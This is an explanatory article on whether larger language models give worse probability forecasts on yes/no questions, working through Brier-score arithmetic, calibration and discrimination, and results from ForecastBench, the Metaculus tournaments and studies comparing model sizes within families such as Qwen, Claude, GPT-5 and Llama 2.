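# Do larger language models forecast yes/no events worse than smaller ones?

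## What would it mean for a larger model to forecast worse?

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, and people increasingly use them in research as forecasters. Researchers ask a model a question about the future, record the probability it gives, and score that probability once they know what happened. Larger models do better than smaller ones at most things, but do they give worse probabilities when forecasting yes/no events?

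Larger models mostly do not forecast yes/no events worse than smaller ones. On most tests with yes/no questions, more capable models forecast at least as well as weaker ones, although more capable does not necessarily mean larger. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a long record of accurate forecasts. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate them, and the leading AI system combines several models with a search for recent information. The clearest result in the other direction is from *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), which found that more capable models made worse forecasts of full numerical distributions, although the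 same models did better on yes/no questions.

Still, because of how forecasts are scored, a larger model can do worse than a smaller one on yes/no questions even when it picks the right side more often.

### From a question to a score

A binary question resolves Yes or No. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects such questions from prediction platforms and generates others from public data. One question, from the forecasting site Metaculus, asks whether the Cavendish banana will account for less than half of worldwide banana exports before 2035. Under its written criteria, it resolves Yes if the share falls below 50% in any year from 2018 to 2034, and the benchmark uses the outcome Metaculus declares. Another question asks for the probability that the average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, France, will be higher on a given date than on the day the forecast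 is due. The published reading determines the outcome. The model answers this question for eight horizons (the time between forecast and outcome), ranging from a week to ten years.

The model's task is to give the probability that the answer will be Yes. Studies differ widely in what else they give the model. Karger and colleagues tried a bare prompt, a prompt with instructions to reason in writing first, and versions that added news articles or the current forecast of the human crowd. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, supplied only the question. Answers also vary between runs, so Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, asked each model the same question five times and averaged the replies. Any comparison of model sizes has to keep these conditions the same, since a small model given the crowd's forecast can simply copy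 it.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, with 0 perfect and 1 the worst possible. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.55 scores 0.55² = 0.3025, a forecast of 0.80 scores 0.64, and a forecast of 0.95 scores 0.9025. If it does happen, the same forecasts score 0.2025, 0.04 and 0.0025. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 therefore lowers the score by less than 0.04 when the event happens and raises it by about 0.26 when it doesn't, so it improves the average only if such events happen more than seven times in eight. Accuracy is the same for all three forecasts because it counts only which side of 50% a forecast falls on. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy only as a sanity check.

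The Brier score is also strictly proper, which means that forecasters worsen their expected score by reporting anything other than their honest best estimate (Siegert, 2013, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*). The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It has no lower bound, so a forecaster who is completely certain of the wrong answer scores negative infinity. For numerical forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold.

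A gap of 0.02 on the same questions is worth taking seriously. In an earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model it had tested at the time, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It estimated that language models were improving by about 0.016 a year.

### What goes into a Brier score

A Brier score means little without a baseline. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A better baseline is the base-rate forecast, which gives every question a probability equal to the share of questions that resolve Yes. If that share is b, the forecast scores b(1 − b). It scored 0.216 on the more recent questions that Li and colleagues drew from the prediction market Polymarket, which corresponds to a split of about 32 to 68 between the two outcomes. On events that happen 5% of the time, it would score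 0.0475. A model that scored 0.10 would be much better than the base-rate forecast on the Polymarket questions but much worse on the rare events, so scores from different question sets should not be ranked together.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability p, and let π(p) be how often the event happened in each group. Then

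Brier score = average of (p − π(p))² − average of (π(p) − b)² + b(1 − b).

The average of (p − π(p))² is the calibration error. It is zero when events to which the model gives 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. The average of (π(p) − b)² measures discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. It is subtracted from the score because more discrimination is better. The remaining term, b(1 − b), is outcome uncertainty, which depends only on the questions and equals the score of the base-rate forecast. A model therefore beats the base rate only if its discrimination exceeds its calibration error. Weather forecasters usually call the calibration error "reliability", although a high value is bad, and call discrimination "resolution". *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023)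 uses the plainer terms. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) derives a similar split for strictly proper scores in general, not only the Brier score.

Li and colleagues tested two tiers of Anthropic's Claude models. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 on, Opus, the more expensive tier, had a calibration error of 0.012, discrimination of 0.034 and outcome uncertainty of 0.215, which gives a score of 0.193 (0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215). Most of that score is outcome uncertainty, which depends on the questions. The model affects only the two smaller terms.

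Good calibration alone is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and one question about whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the candidates. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is much worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts comes true, but her forecasts are clearly more informative. Her Brier score is also lower, and therefore better, at roughly 0.0085 against 0.0099.

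Other scores may rank the same forecasters differently. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of one model on the same questions and varied only the scoring rule used as the reward. The copy trained with the Brier reward had the best Brier score and the best discrimination. The copy trained with the logarithmic reward had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error.

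### How a model can know more and score worse

A small model that picks the right side of a question 60% of the time, and always gives its chosen side a 60% probability, would have a Brier score of 0.24. A larger model that picks the right side 70% of the time, but always gives its chosen side 99%, would score 0.294, which is worse than the small model and worse than answering 50% to everything.

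The general formula is short. Call the accuracy a and the stated confidence c. The model is right with frequency a and then pays (1 − c)²; otherwise it pays c². On average that comes to

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = c² − 2ac + a,

which is the same as (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The squared term is the price of stating the wrong confidence, and it vanishes when c equals a. A model that is right 70% of the time would score 0.21 if it said 70%. As its confidence climbs, so does its score, which reaches the small model's 0.24 at about 87% and the coin-flipper's 0.25 at 90%. Beyond 87%, then, the more accurate model loses. To draw level with the small model while still saying 99% every time, it would have to be right about 75.5% of the time.

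Murphy's split shows where the damage sits. Assume that half the questions resolve Yes and that each model is equally accurate on both sides:

| | Small model | Larger model | Larger model, if it said 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Stated confidence | 60% | 99% | 70% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.084 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
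| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.294 | 0.21 |

The larger model has four times the discrimination of the small one but loses that advantage through overconfidence, meaning its probabilities are nearer 0 or 1 than its record justifies. This is the version of the worry that deserves attention, and also the more hopeful one, because overconfidence can be corrected. If events the model rates at 99% happen only 70% of the time, someone with a record of its past forecasts can adjust for that, but no such adjustment can supply knowledge that a model lacks.

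Overconfidence on only some questions can make a forecaster score worse than one who always states the base rate. Siegert constructs an example with six equally common kinds of events, whose true probabilities are 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%. The forecaster states the exact probability for the first five kinds but says 100% for the 55% events. This raises the calibration error to 0.034, which exceeds the discrimination of 0.029, so the forecaster does worse than the base rate.

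*Change My View?* (2026) contains a real pair of models that behaves somewhat like the example. The models predicted whether an online debate would end in a "delta", which a participant awards to someone who has changed their view. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.312, worse than the 0.282 of the 8-billion version. When the researchers used a small amount of data to rescale the outputs, the scores fell to 0.238 and 0.236, so nearly all of the gap disappeared without any change to the models. The larger model probably leaned towards one answer as well as being overconfident, because rescaling also raised its F1, a measure of how good its yes/no calls are, from 0.555 to 0.776. Merely pulling forecasts towards 50% would not have changed those calls. Even after rescaling, both models did worse than the study's reference forecast.

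### Four things people mean by "larger"

Strictly, a model's size is its number of parameters, the values set by training. Few forecasting studies can vary it, because companies often don't disclose it. Li and colleagues could do so only for Qwen2.5, an openly available model family, using versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Even this comparison didn't vary size alone, because they ran the larger version in a compressed 4-bit format and the smaller one in 16-bit.

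Because Anthropic does not disclose parameter counts, Li and colleagues used price tier as a proxy for the size of Claude models. They list the Sonnet models at $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output, and the Opus models at $15 and $75. A more expensive model may well be larger, but a company can change a price without changing the model, so price is weak evidence of size. The study also compares older and newer versions within a tier and discusses all these comparisons as "scaling", though a newer Opus need not have more parameters than an older one.

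Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It grows with both the parameter count and the amount of training text, so a developer can use the same compute to train a small model on a lot of text or a large one on less. In 2024, Karger and colleagues compared training compute with forecasting scores. They had to estimate the compute themselves for models that the research group Epoch AI had not covered.

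Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. In their list, gpt-5-nano has an ECI of 141 and o3-mini 142, while GPT-4o has 129 and Llama 3.3, with its 70 billion parameters, has 128. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of gpt-5-nano and o3-mini, but their names suggest that they are small. Newer small models overtake older large ones because developers keep improving the data, the design and the post-training (all training after the initial stage of text prediction). Merrill and colleagues note that ECI is correlated with release date, post-training and architecture, and that a correlation across model families cannot show which of them is responsible for an effect.

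Positive scaling means that performance improves as model size or capability rises, and inverse scaling means that it gets worse. The same result can be positive scaling by one measure and inverse scaling by another, so a claim of inverse scaling needs to specify the measure. Suppose gpt-5-nano forecasts better than Llama 3.3. That is positive scaling by ECI, because gpt-5-nano has the higher ECI, but it is inverse scaling by parameter count if gpt-5-nano is the smaller model, as its name suggests.

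Studies with many models usually summarize the trend with a correlation. Merrill and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to +1, and they set the sign so that a positive value means more capable models forecast better. Karger and colleagues report an ordinary correlation of −0.67 between training compute and the Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better, so this negative correlation also means that models trained with more compute tended to forecast better.

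A more capable model can forecast worse than a less capable one even when the rank correlation between capability and forecasting skill is strongly positive. For example, five models ordered from least to most capable might have forecasting ranks of 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, where 1 is the worst. Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Here it equals 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, yet the more capable model forecasts worse in two of the ten possible pairs. Merrill and colleagues found a correlation of +0.45 across 27 models on yes/no questions, which leaves room for many more such pairs. Ranks also don't show how much worse a model is, since a drop of one place could mean a Brier score that is worse by 0.001 or by 0.05.

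## Do more capable models score better on real yes/no questions?

More capable models do score better on average. Since 2024, two large public tests, ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments, have tested dozens of models on real questions about the future, and the stronger models have usually scored better. It is harder to say why, because developers also gave larger models fresher data, better post-training and more time to reason.

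### The 2024 compute trend

Karger and colleagues tested 17 models on 1,000 questions in the first round of ForecastBench. Their "market questions" came from prediction platforms, and their "dataset questions" were generated from public data. Models did especially badly on the half of the 1,000 that paired two questions and required a probability for every combination of answers.

For the human comparison, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered questions from a subset of 200 that included no pairs. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's scored 0.121. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with a prompt that included the crowd's current forecast for each market question. The best model score without those forecasts was 0.136.

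Karger and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the models' Brier scores and the logarithm of their training compute:

Brier score = 0.844 − 0.01213 × ln(training compute).

The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm, but the natural logarithm reproduces its projection. On this line, ten times as much compute lowers the Brier score by about 0.028, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the superforecasters.

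The line relating training compute to Brier score was uncertain from the start. Its correlation of −0.67 has a p-value of 0.046, which under the standard test corresponds to about nine models, so the fit probably left out nearly half of those tested. Extending the line to the superforecasters' score gave a training compute of 6.5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with a 95% interval from 9.7 × 10²⁵ to 8.7 × 10²⁸, an almost 900-fold range. Scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, predicted the Brier score about as well (correlation −0.68, p = 0.003). The 2024 data therefore show that better models forecast better, but they give no reason to think that compute matters more than general quality.

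### From GPT-4 to parity with superforecasters

Testing a model released in 2026 on questions from 2024 would be unfair, because it may have learned the outcomes in training. Later models therefore face different questions, and a plain average would favor models that got easier ones. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, introduced an adjustment for difficulty. On market questions, the main leaderboard now subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gives an event a 30% chance and a model gives it 40%. If the event happens, the market scores 0.49 and the model 0.36, so the model's adjusted score is −0.13, which means it beat the market. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together. If A and B answered one set of questions, and B and C answered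 another, A and C can be compared through B.

On the adjusted scale, the best model's score improved from 0.131 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released nearly two years later. The public's median forecast had dropped from second on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year as models overtook it. Superforecasters still led, but they and GPT-4.5 had answered none of the same questions, so they could only be compared indirectly, through other models. Extending the trend in a straight line, the institute expected the best models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

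AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters a little earlier than expected. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026, its top AI entry, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether superforecasters were more accurate. The entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The tests therefore found no clear difference in accuracy between these entries and the superforecasters, but they did not show that the two are equally accurate. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

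Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts still date from 2024. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Another reason not to treat the top of this leaderboard as a measure of individual models' ability is that entrants may use search, extra training and combinations of models. Cassi's system, for example, generates sub-questions to guide its searches and has another model review the reasoning behind the forecasts. Better searches could raise its ranking without any change to its models.

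ForecastBench scores from different dates in 2026 also can't be compared directly. In March the benchmark switched to a Brier Index, on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. The formula is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score after the institute has added back the average difficulty of the questions, so the index shifts when that average changes. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions in April 2026, against 75.8 for the nearest AI entry. By August the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts in between. Their index fell by 4.7 points because the average difficulty, measured by the market's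 own errors, had risen by more than a third.

### Market and dataset questions rank models differently

The two types of question do not reliably put models in the same order. In the 2024 results, these five models had the same prompt, with instructions to reason first, and the same added information, which for market questions was the crowd's forecast:

| Model | Brier score, dataset questions | Brier score, market questions |
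|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.162 | 0.106 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.169 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.172 | 0.080 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| GPT-4o | 0.186 | 0.069 |

GPT-4o was the best of the five on market questions and the worst on dataset questions. The table somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two rankings, because all five models come from a published top ten ranked by the average of the two scores. A model weak on one type of question could only make that list by being strong on the other. But the two types again had different leaders in October 2025, when OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions.

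GPT-4.5 owed its lead largely to copying market prices. Models on the main leaderboard are given a recent market price in their prompts, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Its forecast matched the market price exactly in 26 of 122 cases, and the median difference was half a percentage point. Market prices are accurate, so copying them earns a good score, but that score is very little evidence of how well the model can forecast on its own.

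On a second leaderboard, where models receive no market forecasts and no tools, the best scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year, compared with 0.015 when the forecasts were supplied. So most of the improvement in the models' own judgment did not show up on the leaderboard that gets more attention, which supplies the forecasts.

ForecastBench runs its own models on identical questions with and without the market price in the prompt. Dominus reports that their median Brier Index on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the score for always answering 50%. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running so many tests.

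Because the market price is so hard to beat, a weak model that copies it can rank above a stronger model that reasons its way to a different forecast. That would look like inverse scaling on the leaderboard, even if the stronger model would score much better when neither model sees the price.

*Beyond Brier* (2026), a preprint by Vaticinus Research, reports a more pessimistic finding. It measures how much information a model's forecast adds to the market price. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026, with about 371,000 resolved forecasts, models added about 0.001 nats (the unit of the logarithmic score when it uses natural logarithms), which is close to nothing. Newer models added no more than older ones, and the trend was, if anything, slightly downward.

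This is compatible with models getting better at forecasting. A model's forecasts can go from much less accurate than the market's to nearly as accurate and still add no information to the market's. The preprint is a useful check on headlines about parity because it suggests that progress on market questions has so far mostly meant catching up with what human crowds already know.

### The Metaculus tournaments

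Metaculus has run tournaments for AI forecasters since 2024. In February 2026 it launched FutureEval, which combines those tournaments with a continuous ranking of major models that all receive the same standard prompt (Metaculus, 2026). FutureEval differs from ForecastBench in its questions, which are written by people and include numerical and multiple-choice questions as well as binary ones. The ranked models also receive current news, and each submission combines five forecasts.

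The main measure is the peer score, which compares a forecaster's logarithmic score with those of other forecasters on the same question. Zero is average and higher is better. A model's peer score combines results from different question types, so it is only indirect evidence about yes/no forecasting.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, finds that using a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, made the largest difference to how bots performed in the first four quarterly tournaments. Very simple bots that gave a frontier model one prompt finished in the top five. Metaculus also ran automated searches for better prompts, but even the best prompts did not raise a weaker model to the level of a frontier model.

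By autumn 2025, 34 of 39 surveyed bot makers used a frontier model, and the differences between bots now came from scaffolding, the software that searches for information, calls the model repeatedly and combines its answers. The top five bots with scaffolding beat their counterparts without it by 5 to 11 peer points per question. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good scaffolding added about as much as nine months of model improvement.

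In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared 65 of its own bots, again with the same prompt. The top of the list contains mostly recent models, but they are far from being in order of release:

| Rank | Model | Average peer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 11.32 | 7.18 to 15.45 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 8.94 | 6.35 to 11.53 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.62 | 5.12 to 12.11 |
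| 4 | o3 | 8.46 | 5.18 to 11.74 |
| 8 | o4-mini, high reasoning | 6.61 | 2.52 to 10.70 |
| 9 | GPT-5.2 | 6.47 | 3.68 to 9.26 |
| 10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.20 | 2.88 to 9.52 |

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and a year later it still beat the much newer GPT-5.2 without high reasoning. So did o4-mini, which is probably a small model. However, with about 300 questions, the intervals overlap too much to rank these models reliably, so a single pair in which the newer or larger model scores worse is weak evidence of inverse scaling.

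Metaculus also compares a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in the first four comparisons, with no steady improvement even as newer models became available. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. They were slightly behind on the 63 binary questions (−2.51) and slightly ahead on the 21 numerical ones (+3.47). Merrill and colleagues found capable models getting worse at numerical forecasts, so one might expect a different pattern. But Metaculus is comparing bots with people rather than strong models with weak ones, and it warns against reading much into such small samples.

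An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that other AI systems finished second and fifth, with humans third and fourth. A year earlier, Metaculus's own bot, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came 37th of 551.

The win is better evidence about complete systems than about models. According to the same report, the best entrants combine models from different firms, have them gather data and argue over the answer, and in some cases add data that the public models cannot easily reach. How a system is built can matter a lot. In the Spring 2026 Cup, a system from the start-up Preseen came third, while Metaculus's bot, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 model with a news feed, came 33rd of 1,130. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports the third-place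 finish. Its author works with Preseen but describes Cup results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialized systems.

### What else changed with each new model

Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* comes closest to a clean comparison of many individual models on yes/no questions. It gave 12 models the same 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024 and the same short news summaries. OpenAI's o3 had the best Brier score at 0.135, followed by o3-pro at 0.139, GPT-4.1 at 0.154 and o4-mini at 0.159. Most of the others scored between 0.18 and 0.21. GPT-4o-mini, which Lu considers probably the smallest of the twelve, scored 0.274 and was the only one to do worse than answering 50% every time. Professional forecasters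 still did significantly better than the models on the questions both groups answered.

This is probably positive scaling with capability, but the models' ranking on the same questions also depended partly on the prompt. When Lu asked the models to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome, o3 dropped from first place to fifth, with a score of 0.199, and GPT-4.1 moved into first with 0.184.

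The more serious problem is that the better models were also newer, so they differed in ways unrelated to size. One difference is the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. GPT-4.1's cutoff was eight months later than GPT-4o's, and its Brier score was 0.034 better. Some of that gain may come from knowing more about the months before the questions opened. Results on Daily Oracle, a benchmark cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, support this. Performance on its true/false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the training data aged, and supplying recent articles narrowed the gap without closing it. A new model could therefore beat an old one of the same size by being better informed.

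But fresher data can't be the whole explanation. In Lu's test, DeepSeek-V3 had a later training cutoff than o3 and GPT-4.1, yet it scored worse than both, at 0.180.

Recent models can also reason at length before they answer, and developers train them to do this well. The spring Metaculus results allow a rough check of how much this helps, because the table above lists two models both with and without high reasoning. High reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.2 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 2.7. At 0.9 points a month, that equals two or three months of model progress. The intervals overlap here too, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but parameter count cannot explain any of it because each pair is the same model on two settings.

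Lu's results also include a likely case of a newer small model beating an older large one, since o4-mini had a Brier score of 0.159 and GPT-4o had 0.188. o4-mini's score was better by 0.115 than that of GPT-4o-mini, an older model also labeled "mini". That difference is about four times the improvement the 2024 line predicts for ten times as much compute.

The 2024 line has the same weakness. When its models were developed, developers were improving data and post-training while increasing compute, so the 0.028 points per tenfold increase include some benefit from those improvements. Isolating the effect of size would require models with the same training data, cutoff and post-training but different numbers of parameters. Models from a single family come closer to that than anything on these leaderboards.

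## What happens when models of one family differ in size?

The larger model usually forecasts better, but often only slightly. Developers tend to release a model in several sizes, which generally have similar designs and training data and the same training cutoff.

Models in the same family can differ in more than size, since developers may give them different post-training. Researchers can test the effect of size itself only in open families such as Qwen and Llama, which have published parameter counts.

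### Qwen and Claude on Polymarket questions

Li and colleagues drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets and gave six models the question and nothing else. About half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest resolved on or after June 30, 2025. The models had these Brier scores:

| Model | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from June 30, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
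| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters (7B) | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters (32B) | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Base-rate forecast | 0.233 | 0.216 |

The larger Qwen model did better on both sets. To check that this wasn't luck, Li and colleagues subtracted one model's score from the other's on each of the later questions and averaged the differences. This paired comparison removes most of the noise from question difficulty, because a surprising outcome worsens both models' scores. The 32B model scored 0.024 better on average, with a 95% interval from 0.014 to 0.035.

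With that improvement, Qwen went from significantly worse than the base-rate forecast to statistically indistinguishable from it. The comparison slightly disadvantages both models, because the base-rate forecast uses the true share of questions that resolved Yes, which nobody could have known in advance.

This is the best available test of parameter count on recent yes/no questions, because the two models have the same cutoff (October 2023) and known sizes. The difference in numerical precision probably doesn't explain the result. Li and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of the larger model, and compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so the uncompressed version might have outperformed the smaller model by more. But they report Murphy's split only for Opus, so it isn't clear whether the larger Qwen model was better calibrated or better at separating events that happened from those that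 didn't.

The Claude tiers hardly differed in score. On the later questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.003 better than Sonnet 4.5 (interval from 0.011 better to 0.004 worse), and Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 worse than Sonnet 4.6 (interval from 0.005 better to 0.014 worse). The four Claude models also tended to miss the same questions. Their squared errors had an average correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the two Qwen models.

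The only significant difference among the Claude models was that Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.017. A newer Opus isn't necessarily larger, so this result isn't evidence about the effect of size. It may also be due to chance, since it was one of five comparisons and its interval barely excludes zero.

Li and colleagues call the later questions "post-cutoff", but they chose the boundary to suit the earliest Claude cutoff, March 2025 for Opus 4.1. They should have used the latest cutoff to keep the outcomes out of every model's training data. The cutoffs they list for Sonnet 4.5 (July 2025), Opus 4.6 (August 2025) and Sonnet 4.6 (January 2026) all fall after the "post-cutoff" questions begin. The cutoff they list for Sonnet 4.6 is also a month after the release date they give for it, so at least one of those two dates must be wrong.

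Leakage, meaning that a model learned some outcomes in training, would favor the newer models. By the paper's count, 480 questions resolved between the training cutoffs of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, so only Sonnet 4.6 could have learned those outcomes, yet it did no better than Sonnet 4.5. Leakage is a bigger problem for the comparison between Opus and Sonnet, because Sonnet had the later cutoff in both generations, which could have hidden a small advantage for Opus.

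Sonnet 4.6 also failed to give a readable probability for about 23% of the later questions. Comparisons with it leave out those questions, which may not be typical of the rest.

### Siblings with the same evidence

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave models from the same family the same up-to-date evidence, so the models didn't have to rely only on what they had learned in training. The researchers work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems. Their software wrote 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts and filtered them to 1,499, most of them about events before the end of 2025. In October 2025, GPT-5 searched the web for each question, and then GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini made separate forecasts from GPT-5's research. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash likewise made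 separate forecasts from Gemini 2.5 Pro's research.

| Model | Brier score | 95% interval | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141 to 0.157 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.146 to 0.163 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155 to 0.176 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.168 to 0.191 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

The larger model in each pair forecast better. The intervals within each pair overlap, but they include variation from the choice of questions, which affects both models. When Bosse and colleagues resampled their questions 10,000 times, GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of the samples, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Flash in all of them.

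GPT-5 was slightly less well calibrated than GPT-5 Mini, which made its score 0.003 worse, but its better discrimination improved the score by 0.009, so it did 0.006 better overall. A larger model could do worse than a smaller one if its calibration loss exceeded its discrimination gain, but here the gain was three times the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro had both better calibration and better discrimination than Flash.

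The models in each pair were given the same research, so these gaps measure only how well they turned evidence into a probability. A smaller model that had to do its own searches might have fallen further behind. But the questions may favor capable models, since the filter kept only those on which better research and judgment should improve forecasts. Bosse and colleagues treated the larger models' better scores as a sign that the questions were good. The filter didn't use the outcomes, so this reasoning isn't circular, but the filter does make the set less neutral than a random sample of events. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* reports that larger models "consistently outperform" smaller ones in the same family, but its evidence is only these two pairs.

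*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* adds two more pairs, again with the same news for every model. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini by 0.086, by far the largest gap in favor of a family's larger model on a standard Brier score with news supplied. The other pair comes from the Qwen3 family and has known sizes, but which model is larger depends on how parameters are counted. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, about seven times as many as Qwen3-32B, but it uses only about 22 billion of them for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion.

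Qwen3-235B scored 0.192 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.207, each with a standard error of about 0.012. Lu also tried the prompt that asks for a fictional scene between two forecasters, and tested both prompts on 130 questions for which the news came from the day each question opened. The 235B model did better in three of the four combinations of prompt and question set. The 32B model did better with the fictional scene on the 130 questions, scoring 0.179 against 0.190, but the difference was smaller than the standard error of either score. The results weakly suggest that forecasts improve with total parameters.

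### Where the larger sibling did worse

Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, provides the clearest case of a larger model doing worse on real yes/no questions. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) tested three sizes with two prompts, one that asked for the forecast directly and one that had the model reason in writing first:

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
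|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.353 | 0.264 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.226 | 0.268 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.283 | 0.282 |

When the models reasoned first, scores got slightly worse with each increase in size. They fell by a total of 0.018 from 7B to 70B, only a little more than the statistical uncertainty. With direct answers, the 70B model did 0.057 worse than the 13B model, a gap much too large to be noise, but 0.070 better than the 7B model, so scores did not steadily improve or worsen with size.

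Five of the six scores are worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The human crowd scored 0.149 on the same test. When models' forecasts are this uninformative, their ranking depends mainly on how far their answers are from 50%. Suppose half of the questions resolve Yes and a model answers 30% or 70% at random. It scores 0.09 when its answer is on the right side of 50% and 0.49 when it isn't, for an average of 0.29. Always answering 50% is just as uninformed but scores 0.25. So the 13B model could have beaten the 70B model just by giving more cautious forecasts.

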